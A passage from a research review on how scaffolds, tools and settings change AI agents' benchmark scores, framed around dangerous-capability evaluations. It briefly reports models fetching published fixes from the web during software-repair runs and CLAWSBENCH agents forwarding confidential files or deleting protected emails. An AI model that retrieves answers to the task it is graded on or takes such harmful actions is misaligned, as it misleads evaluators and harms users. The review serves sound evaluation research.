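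Huang, Mao and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems*, had far more complete data. They measured every combination of settings for 15 to 20 options in the compiler LLVM, the web server Apache and the database SQLite, using a grid of values for numerical options. Across 32 workloads, they measured more than 86 million configurations over six months. The importance of individual options was fairly stable across workloads, with a median correlation of 0.71 to 0.85 depending on the program. Interactions were less stable. They were most consistent in Apache, where the average correlation was still only 0.53.

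Jamshidi and colleagues counted the interactions present in both environments, and some of their environment changes affected only the hardware. Huang and colleagues compared the strength of interactions across workloads. Together, the results suggest that the list of important options carries over best and that the strength of their interactions carries over least well. If the same is true of AI agents, evaluators would need to estimate interactions again for each new family of tasks.

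An option's average effect can also differ from its effect in a particular configuration. Huang and colleagues switched one LLVM option in all 524,288 combinations of the others, and it made performance worse in 50.4% of them and better in 49.6%. Such an option would look irrelevant in a model with only main effects, though it could matter a great deal in the best configuration.

If options did not interact, engineers could find the best configuration by tuning each option separately. But on average, between 2.6% and 4.2% of configurations were local optima, meaning that no single change would improve them. LLVM alone had more than 40,000 configurations where someone changing one option at a time could get stuck. If AI agents behave similarly, an expert team could reach a configuration that no single change would improve but that still performs well below the best one.

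Huang and colleagues also argue that interactions among three or more options are common. Terms combining up to five options helped explain the measurements, and decision trees fit better as they grew deeper, even beyond ten levels. Tree depth is only indirect evidence of interactions, because a tree also needs many levels to represent many effects that simply add up. But the trees and the local optima together make it risky to assume that a formula with terms only for single options and pairs is complete.

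### Accurate models and poor picks

Oh and colleagues found that even an accurate model can pick poor configurations, and later studies found similar problems. Huang and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network on 1% of the configurations for each workload, then used each to predict the 1,000 best configurations of LLVM. The two lists contained only 4–7% of the true top 1,000.

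Both models also predicted scores that were too high for poor configurations and too low for good ones. An evaluator who used the highest predicted score to estimate the maximum would therefore tend to underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

Chen, Gong and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Can Lie*, combined 10 predictive models with 17 tuners (programs that search for good configurations) on 29 software systems. In many of the 13,612 cases they examined, accuracy was a poor guide to which model would lead to the best configuration. When the tuner kept updating its model with new measurements, the most accurate model led to the best configuration in only 16–18% of comparisons. The figure was still below 50% when the model was fixed after its initial training.

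Whether the tuner updated its model mattered more. With a fixed model, the best tuner did worse than the best direct search on 28 of the 29 systems and tied on the other. The direct search could make as many measurements as the model had used for training. The loss was below 5% on 17 systems but much larger on a few. When the tuner updated its model during the search, it beat direct search on 16 systems, tied on 10 and lost on 3. An evaluator who wants the highest score should therefore test the configurations that the model recommends, add the results to the data and refit the model.

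One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy averages the error over all configurations, while the search depends on a few near the top. Another is that a less accurate model can be easier to search. *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Liang and Chen, 2025) gives an example in which a smooth but less accurate model led to better configurations than a more accurate one, because the search was less likely to get stuck at a local optimum. The paper proposes judging a model by whether it preserves the overall shape of the space and has fewer local optima. This test picked the more useful model in 78% of cases.

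### What the models are good for

Velez and colleagues, who build these models, write that direct search is often better at finding a maximum because it doesn't require understanding the whole space. They value the models for explaining a program's behaviour and supporting decisions, such as whether encryption is worth the time it adds. They also describe a developer who was surprised by how little influence an option had, which pointed to a possible bug. In an AI agent, a search tool with no effect might likewise be broken.

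Models can also narrow the search. When Huang and colleagues used their models to pick 10,000 LLVM configurations instead of 1,000, the list contained roughly 30–50% of the true top 1,000. A random list of that length would contain about 0.6%. An evaluator could use a model to discard most of the space, then have an expert team or a search program work on what remains.

Once evaluators know which options raise the score most, they can also advise the developer on which ones to restrict. In the tools-and-retrieval example, someone who uses both scores 60%. Blocking tools would lower that to 25%, while blocking retrieval would lower it to 35%. A list of best-found scores doesn't contain this information unless the team happened to test the configuration with each option removed.

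A model also predicts the maximum for the whole space, including configurations that nobody has run. This would be a true ceiling if the formula contained every term that matters and the evaluator had estimated each one exactly. A formula with only single and pair terms will miss an agent that succeeds only when three options are on, and the software evidence gives little reason to rule that out. Evaluators can check for such failures by running some of the configurations with the highest predictions, and some random ones, without using them to fit the formula. Accurate predictions for these configurations would make the model more credible, though they couldn't rule out a failure on a rare combination outside the test sample.

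### Settings of a language model

Zine and colleagues tested this method on 254 of the trillions of text-generation configurations they had counted. To select them, they used a feature model, a diagram of the settings and the rules for combining them, which a program can use to find valid configurations. They drew 158 with two programs that aim for pairwise coverage and the other 96 at random. They ran each configuration ten times on the 164 Python exercises in HumanEval+, using three openly available coding models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

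Random forests trained on 80% of the data predicted pass@1 on the remaining 20% with an average error of about 1 percentage point, and explained 99% of the variance. They explained 95% of the variance in energy use and 94% in response time. Combining all three samples gave the best results overall.

Explaining 99% of the variance was probably easier than it sounds. Some settings ruin the output, and two configurations solved no exercises. A predictive model can explain much of the variance by separating such failures from configurations that work. The differences among good configurations were smaller. The best 7-billion-weight model solved 75% of the exercises when it always chose the most likely next token, and 80% when it explored three or four possible continuations at once, which used more than twice the energy. The predictive model's average error of 1 point is a fifth of that gain,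 and the average doesn't show whether errors were larger among the best configurations.

Zine and colleagues also ranked pairs of settings by their combined effect. For example, they associate a drop of 0.65 in pass@1 with combining a repetition penalty of 0.6 and always choosing the most likely token. Their method doesn't subtract the separate effects of the two settings, so this drop isn't an interaction as defined here and may come mostly from the penalty itself.

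The experiment shows that a few hundred configurations can be enough to predict how generation settings affect a small model on short programming exercises. But the models had no tools, retrieval or agent loop. Those options change what a model can look up and do, so they may interact more strongly than generation settings. Only experiments on agents can show whether a few hundred configurations would still be enough.

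## Do scaffold changes exceed the noise of a rerun?

Before fitting a formula to an agent's scores, an evaluator needs to know whether changing the configuration affects the scores more than chance does. Researchers have often tested this by swapping the whole scaffold while keeping the model fixed, with conflicting results. Some report spreads of more than 20 percentage points between scaffolds, while others report differences of a few points, about as large as those between two runs of the same set-up.

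### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested three openly available models in two scaffolds, at two temperature settings each, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

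In theory, a model at temperature zero should answer the same way every time, but the scores still varied between runs. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between reruns on 500 tasks, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each configuration to detect a 2-point gain reliably, 36 to detect a 1-point gain, and one to detect a 10-point gain. Smaller task sets are noisier. On 45 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 5 points, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

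The same experiment found a scaffold effect far too large to be noise. The model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, scored slightly higher there (34.4%) than in nano-agent (31.4%).

### Three products and seven models

Liu and Han compared three scaffolds that programmers use daily. Claude Code and OpenCode have long system prompts and several file tools, and they automatically condense long histories. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never condenses the history. Liu and Han ran seven models in each scaffold on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks rated as taking more than an hour. They reran every model in at least one scaffold, and five models in all three. The table shows the share of these tasks that each model solved,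 averaged over its runs. The last column shows the largest change in the number of tasks solved between runs of the same model in the same scaffold.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Largest change on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% | 2 tasks |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% | 3 tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% | 2 tasks |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% | 3 tasks |
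| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% | 3 tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% | 1 task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% | 1 task |

No scaffold is consistently best. Averaged over the seven models, the largest difference between any two scaffolds is 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals exclude an average difference above 5 points.

Liu and Han also counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, and swapping the scaffold also changed 13%. Swapping the model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancel out, so the total score moves less.

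When only one scaffold solved a task, a rerun did not reliably give the same result. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which one scaffold solved a task and another failed it in both rounds of runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in 5 of these cases, and the two swapped results in the other 7. Twelve cases are too few to show that this holds generally, but if it does, an attacker who tries a task once in each of three scaffolds gains little more than one who tries it three times in a single scaffold.

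Scaffolds change how an agent works. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analysed 64,380 runs and found large differences in every kind of action they measured when the scaffold changed and the model stayed the same. But in Liu and Han's data, the model edited mostly the same files whichever scaffold it used. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, pairs of runs in different scaffolds scored 0.79 and pairs in the same scaffold scored 0.80.

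### The 5-point bound and its exceptions

Four of the models also attempted the other 447 tasks, of which 445 could produce a score. Three pairs of scaffolds for each model make twelve comparisons. In eight of them, the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Liu and Han chose the 5-point threshold only after running these tasks, but the intervals don't depend on it, and none of the eight extends more than 4.7 points from zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

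Such bounds require hundreds of tasks. Two runs typically disagree on about 6 of the 45 hard tasks. If all six disagreements favour the same scaffold, the probability of so lopsided a result by chance is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3%, which just passes the usual 5% significance test. If there are only five disagreements and all favour the same scaffold, the probability is 6%, which fails. A real difference of 13 points on 45 tasks would therefore reach significance only about half the time. With 445 tasks, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

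A single run can mislead even on the larger set. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on these tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. On the rerun, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

The four comparisons without a 5-point bound all involve OpenCode with one of the Qwen models. The clearest difference is for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode allowed at most 32,000 tokens in one response and did not ask the model to continue when it hit that limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code's limit interrupted the same model in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted it to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, the model's successes rose from 86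 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This suggests that the limit was part of the cause, though the increase was not statistically significant.

OpenCode also had the largest lead, 14 points over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks (two runs, 90% interval 7 to 23). On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with the same model. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a scaffold's advantage on one model or set of tasks will hold on another. Liu and Han point out that an experiment on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, also found effects specific to pairings of model and scaffold.

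Two smaller tests outside software repair gave similar results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals exclude differences between scaffolds of more than 2 points. On 150 data-analysis tasks, the Claude Code scaffold ranked first in one run and last in the next.

### METR's scaffolds against commercial ones

In February 2026 METR checked whether its own general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR's ReAct scaffold is a loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and repeats. In its Triframe scaffold, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

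METR estimated a time horizon for each pairing of model and scaffold, then resampled the results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds performed equally well. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5% of the resamples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

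METR looked for faults that could have hidden an advantage for the products. In tasks where they did much worse, it found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. It also tested Claude Code with a budget of 32 million tokens, because results were still improving near the original limit of 8 million. The larger budget barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

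Some failures seemed to occur because the products were designed for conversation but were run without a user. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan and submitted a solution it had identified as poor. METR thought that modest changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, might produce moderately better results. It had not tested GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, but its researcher doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon.

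Finding no significant difference doesn't limit how large the difference could be. Even a doubling of the horizon would matter, since in METR's 2024 example a doubling required gains of 25 points on each of two levels of hard tasks. The comparison is good evidence that METR had not missed a large improvement available from a standard product, but weaker evidence about a scaffold adapted to long, unattended tasks.

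### Why some studies find spreads above 20 points

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences on 350 software-repair tasks. The paper's first version compared five scaffolds in single runs and reported a spread of 27.4 points for Qwen 3.6-flash. The authors later tested seven scaffolds with three models and ran each pairing three times. The spread was still 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 points for the other two models. Rerun noise can't explain gaps of that size in three-run averages.

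The spread between the best and worst scaffold depends heavily on how bad the worst one is. Zheng and colleagues' top three scaffolds scored 81.7%, 79.8% and 79.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the models Liu and Han used. The lowest, GenericAgent, scored 71.5%, but running it on the whole benchmark cost about $12, compared with $36 for the top scorer. The best scaffolds were about as close together as the products in Liu and Han's study, and weaker or cheaper ones accounted for the rest of the spread.

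The revised results of Yao and colleagues show a similar pattern. They tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, the highest and lowest average scores were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points. It scored between 58.3 and 65.1 in five scaffolds, but 34.3 in Nanobot and 25.9 in Goose. In Goose, it repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files through the command line.

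Models with higher average scores generally varied less between scaffolds, perhaps because they can work around such obstacles. This advantage is smaller when only fully completed tasks count. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points between scaffolds. Yao and colleagues ran each pairing of model and scaffold only once, so the smaller gaps may be partly noise.

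Epoch AI also reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are the largest gaps found, so many pairs of scaffolds may still score close together.

### Faults in the connection to the benchmark

A scaffold can also score badly because its output doesn't fit the test's format. Zheng and colleagues first connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to their benchmark in the simplest way they could, by sending it the bug report and asking for a patch (a file listing exact changes line by line) in its final message. Small errors in line numbers or surrounding text made many patches unusable. With GLM 5.1 as its model, OpenClaw solved 19.1% of the tasks in this setup.

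They then let the agent edit the files directly and had the test software produce the patch from those edits. The score rose to 73.4% with the same model. When they later ran each setup three times, the first averaged 19.3% and the second 71.2%. The second setup changed several things, so the patch format may not account for the whole gain. But an evaluator who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated what the model could do in OpenClaw.

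Smaller faults are easier to overlook. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, and the download fails if the evaluator has cut the network connection. Liu and Han therefore installed the program in advance. On the hard tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower without the program, although 45 tasks are too few to be sure of that difference.

Unequal budgets make other comparisons hard to interpret. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models once on 50 tasks in each of three scaffolds. They limited Goose and OpenHands to 40 turns but could not cap OpenCode's turns, and it exceeded 40 on 12% of tasks with one model and 29% with the other. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, and the uncertainty interval for that largest difference ran from 0 to 18 points. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which Vats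 and Golev attribute mainly to the amount of text in each turn.

Liu and Han also found that scaffolds differed more in cost than in success. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in its most expensive scaffold as in its cheapest, but did not solve detectably more tasks.

### Access to published answers

In the early runs that Liu and Han discarded, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the web in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), and then edited a file in 310 of those. Of the scored attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, so allowing network access had very different effects on different models.

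A model can sometimes find the answers to a task even without a network connection. Zheng and colleagues found the official fixes in the stored project history of their non-Python tasks. When they deleted that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5, in single runs. If one scaffold can reach the answers and another can't, a comparison of their scores partly measures that difference in access. Evaluators should therefore give every scaffold the same access.

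### An evaluator's own scaffold

For an evaluator, the important gap is between their own scaffold and the best one available. *CORE-Bench* tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The researchers who run its leaderboard built a scaffold for it called CORE-Agent. In December 2025, they reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code. Correcting grading errors and removing one impossible task raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

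The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists both original scores as single runs, equivalent to 19 and 35 successes on 45 tasks. That 36-point difference is about five times the 7-point standard deviation estimated above for two runs of this size, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent led by 23 tasks to 19, and a rerun might well reverse that order.

METR and the CORE-Bench researchers compared Claude Code with different baselines, which may explain why their results for Opus 4.5 seem to conflict. METR's baseline, ReAct, is a simple loop that left the model free to choose its approach. CORE-Bench's baseline, CORE-Agent, includes detailed instructions that had helped weaker models, but the researchers suspect these instructions hindered the stronger Opus 4.5. They also suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code. They tested neither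 explanation, and the tasks also differed from METR's.

A dangerous-capability evaluation built around an older in-house scaffold could have the same problem. Evaluators can check for this by running at least one current product on the same tasks. If a test has 40 tasks and its rerun noise is similar to that of SWE-bench Verified, ten runs with each of two scaffolds would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 7 points on those tasks. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, the 800 attempts would cost about $8,000.

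### Scaffolds built for one purpose

If a current product does no better than the evaluator's scaffold, the evaluator has good reason to think the scaffold isn't broken or badly out of date. That result doesn't limit what a scaffold built for one task could achieve. Liu and Han's bound applies to a configuration space with three members, all general-purpose products that let the model run commands and read the results. A specialised scaffold might add expert documents, unusual tools or a program that tests hundreds of candidate answers.

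The tasks also left little room for improvement. On the 391 tasks of the larger set that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three scaffolds, it solved between 93% and 95%, so no scaffold could have beaten the weakest of the three by more than 7 points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen some of its problems in training. A model that has memorized a fix may succeed in any competent scaffold, which would make scaffolds look more alike than they would on new tasks.

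Other tests in Claude Code suggest that Opus 5 didn't depend on particular tools for these tasks. It solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks in unmodified runs, 36 or 37 without the file-editing tools and 34 without the command line. But in the Chartography example, adding tools doubled the score. A specialised scaffold can help most when the standard products lack something the task requires.

Zheng and colleagues' comparison included one specialised scaffold, which an automated search called Meta-Harness produced by rewriting GenericAgent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the rewrite raised GenericAgent's score by only 3.4 points, even though the search used feedback from the same tasks as the final test. The new score, 74.9%, was still almost 7 points below that of the best general-purpose scaffold. A specialised scaffold can therefore be worse than a good general-purpose product, but one automated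 search from a weak starting point is little evidence of what a skilled team could build.

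## Do options interact with each other and with the model?

Swapping a whole scaffold changes many options at once. Evaluators could learn more for less money by testing each option separately on one convenient model and adding up the gains, but only if each option has roughly the same effect regardless of the model and the other options in use. Several experiments from 2026 varied options or scaffolds in combination on harmless tasks, and in most of them the gains did not add up.

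### Three scaffolds and five models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered four predictions and a plan of analysis before collecting any data. The tasks were 139 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which call for web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Of these, 53 were at the easier Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2. Each of five models attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds:

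- ReAct, the simple loop in which the agent acts and reads the result;
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plans, acts and judges its own answer in separate roles;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a full plan without tools, then starts afresh with the plan and the tools.

The table shows success rates at Level 2, excluding runs that a software defect spoiled. Each gap is the highest of the three scores minus the lowest.

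| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap if spoiled runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

The defect affected only the Claude models. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read, which spoiled 314 runs, all in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Starace reports results both with and without these runs. For Opus, 43 of the 258 Planner-Actor-Rater runs at Level 2 were affected. Counting all 43 as failures puts the scaffold's lead over ReAct at 14 points, and counting them all as successes puts it at 31. The 28-point figure assumes that they would have succeeded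 about as often as the others. That may overstate the lead, because the error tended to occur after the agent's history had grown long enough for the software to trim it, which probably happened more often on hard questions.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so Opus may have gained from the search tool rather than the planning. Starace acknowledges that only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds isolates the structure of the loop. In that comparison, Haiku did 26 points better with Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini did 11 points worse, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The defect can't explain this reversal, because it didn't affect Gemini, and Haiku's lead would still be 12 points if every spoiled run had gone against it.

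Starace also tested the interaction by fitting a logistic regression with and without terms for each pairing of scaffold and model. The extra terms improved the fit far more than chance would (p < 0.0001), regardless of how Starace treated the spoiled runs. The regression works in log-odds, so the result isn't just an artifact of measuring gains in percentage points. But it treats repeated attempts at a question as independent after adjusting for the question's difficulty, which probably makes the p-value too small. The intervals for Haiku and Gemini don't have this problem, because Starace calculated them by resampling whole questions.

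No two scaffolds' scores differ significantly for GPT-5.5. Starace calls the model's gap borderline because its interval excludes zero. But the gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and an interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence of a real difference than it would usually be.

Liu and Han found the same kind of interaction in software repair. On their larger task set, they tested whether the difference between two scaffolds was the same for all four models. They rejected this for both comparisons involving OpenCode (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001), but not for Claude Code against mini-SWE-agent (p = 0.06). The effect of a single option can also depend on the scaffold. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered without first writing out its reasoning, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. The 11-point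 drop is only five of 45 tasks, so this comparison needs a rerun.

Starace's own runs had reasoning mode off to save money, although the registered plan called for it to be on. A model that reasons before acting may already do some of what a separate planner does, so the gaps could be different with reasoning on.

### Three tools for one agent

To learn how tools interact, evaluators need to test every combination of them. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.2. The agent had to translate 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. It was given each possible combination of three tools: feedback from the Lean compiler (F), a search for names and definitions in Lean's mathematical library (S), and a smaller model that drafts translations (T). A translation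 counted as a success if it compiled and two AI judges agreed that it kept the theorem's meaning.

| Tools besides feedback | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Translator | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Both | 36.00% | 60.50% |

Feedback adds 32.3 points, search 6.8 and the translator 0.9, each averaged over the settings of the other two tools. But search adds 12.4 points on average when the agent has no feedback and only 1.25 when it does, so the interaction between the two is −11.1 points. The translator adds 3.9 points without feedback and subtracts 2.0 with it, an interaction of −5.9. Search and the translator hardly interact (−0.4).

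Written as a performance-influence model that starts from no tools, the eight scores are

19.75 + 41.5F + 13.25S + 4.75T − 12.5FS − 7.25FT − 1.75ST + 2.75FST.

An evaluator who had tested each tool alone would add the first four numbers and predict 79% for the full set. Adding log-odds instead gives 81%. The agent scored 60.5%, slightly less than with feedback alone. Including the pair terms brings the prediction to 57.75%. A model with single options and pairs would have been good enough here, but leaving out the pairs would have overestimated the score by about 20 percentage points.

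Zhang and colleagues attribute the overlap between search and compiler feedback to the fact that both draw on the same installed copy of the library. The compiler's error messages contain much of the information a search would find. Search still cut the number of compiler calls by 27–30%.

The estimated three-way interaction is small, but the experiment was too imprecise to detect a moderate one. Zhang and colleagues give 95% margins of error of about 3 points for the main effects. If the errors in the eight scores are similar and independent, the margins are about twice as large for the averaged pair interactions and four times as large for the three-way interaction. On those assumptions, feedback and search clearly interact, it is doubtful that feedback and the translator do, and the three-way interaction could be anywhere from about −10 to +16 points.

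The row without tools is also not quite comparable with the rest, because the model answered only once there but could work for up to 24 steps in every other configuration. Some of a tool's apparent effect may come from the extra steps, though probably only a small part, since the translator and the extra steps together added less than 5 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached 65.5% with all three tools. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compiler feedback contributes the most regardless of the model, but they didn't run either model with only some of the tools, so they can't know which tool produced each model's gain. The effect of feedback did depend on the subject, adding 53 points in complex analysis and about 20 in algebra and topology.

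### Two sets of instructions

In the Lean experiment, tools substituted for each other. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) found the same with instructions. Its agents did office work in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage, with two optional sets of instructions. The skills were reference files on how to operate each service, and the meta prompt gave ten general rules, such as processing every item and never leaking confidential information. The agents attempted each of the 44 tasks five times per configuration. The table shows success rates on the 20 that tested ordinary performance. The last column gives the rate an evaluator would predict by adding the two separate gains.

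| Model and scaffold | Neither | Skills | Meta prompt | Both | Both, by addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0% | 22% | 26% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 2% | 26% | 27% | 41% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 8% | 55% | 62% | 58% | 109% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% | 58% | 58% | 56% | 116% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10% | 56% | 59% | 61% | 105% |

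For Flash-Lite, the gain from using skills and the meta prompt together was close to the sum of their separate gains, and the shortfall of about 10 points was not significant. For the two stronger models, either option alone produced nearly all of the combined gain, and the interactions of −44 to −60 points were highly significant. An evaluator who tested only Flash-Lite would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other two models. Statistically, this is a three-way interaction between skills, meta prompt and model.

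Li and colleagues attribute the negative interactions to a limit on how many of the tasks the models could do at all. Even their best configuration never passed 16 of the 44 tasks. Another reason may be that both options supplied the same missing information, which an agent needs only once. Without either option, 39–65% of runs ended within three steps, often because the agent didn't realise it had access to the services. The meta prompt names the commands for reaching these services, in addition to giving general rules.

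The scaffold could also supply some of what the two options provided. With neither option, GPT-5.4 solved 1% of the tasks in OpenClaw and 30% in Codex. With both, it solved 53% and 59%. The gap between the scaffolds shrank from 29 percentage points to 6 once the evaluators had told the agent how to do the job, which may help explain why studies disagree about how much scaffolds matter.

The other 24 tasks tempted the agent to do harm, for instance by forwarding confidential files or deleting protected emails. Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI took a harmful action in 0% of these runs with neither option, 13% with the meta prompt, 48% with skills and 33% with both. Together, the options raised the rate by 27.5 points less than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction was significant, although the two options' effects on the same model's success rate had nearly added up. For Sonnet in Claude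 Code, the four rates were 1%, 15%, 21% and 13%. Agents with neither option did little harm because they did little at all. These rates measure carelessness, not skill at causing harm, but they show that two options can be almost independent on one measure and interact strongly on another.

Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two options in only five of their eleven pairings of model and scaffold. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only with both options or neither, so it is unclear which option helped those models. They also wrote the meta prompt after studying failures on 40 of the same 44 tasks, and warn that the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

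### Whether stronger models depend less on their set-up

Starace had predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold. If so, evaluators could reduce the safety margin they add for untested configurations with each generation of models. At Level 1, excluding the spoiled runs, the gaps between scaffolds were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. At Level 2 they were 26, 22 and 28, so Starace rejected the prediction.

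Part of the explanation may be how much room each model had to improve. Opus scored between 81% and 84% on the Level 1 questions with every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little. On the harder questions, it had more room to improve and was capable enough to use the help. Haiku had even more room, but it did worse with the scaffold that had it follow a complete plan.

A change of set-up affects stronger models more in some tests and less in others. In OpenClaw, adding skills and the meta prompt together raised Flash-Lite's success rate from zero to 39% and Claude Opus 4.6's from zero to 63%. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from moving to Claude Code, while the older Opus 4.1 did slightly worse there. But Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores generally varied less between scaffolds, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same in all three of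 Liu and Han's scaffolds on tasks it nearly always solved. The set-up seems to matter most on tasks that a model could do but that its current set-up prevents it from doing. A stronger model has fewer such tasks among the easy ones and more among the hard ones. Evaluators therefore shouldn't reduce the margin just because a model is newer, especially on dangerous tasks where it has only begun to succeed.

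### Five options at once

In the largest of these experiments, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (*Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, 2026) asked agents to find and operate specialist scientific programs, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. They varied five things together: how much the agent knew about the right program (four levels), how it reasoned (three), how firmly it was prompted to check its work (four), its time limit (three) and the size of the model (three). They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, 8,640 runs in total.

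Information had the largest effect on the score in all three tasks where the specialist program beat the language model. Scores at its best and worst levels differed by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between reruns, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times for model size and at most 0.3 times for the time limit.

The average effect of time was small because it combined effects in opposite directions. With more time, all three models finished a larger share of runs, but the average score of finished runs rose for the largest model and fell for the two smaller ones. Some of that fall could come from poor runs that would have timed out without a score under a shorter limit. But Wiedmann and colleagues found largely the same pattern when they compared only configurations that finished under every time limit. More time raised the score only when the agent knew how to use the right program. They suggest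 that a poorly informed agent may mostly use extra time to finish a bad approach, though they didn't test this.

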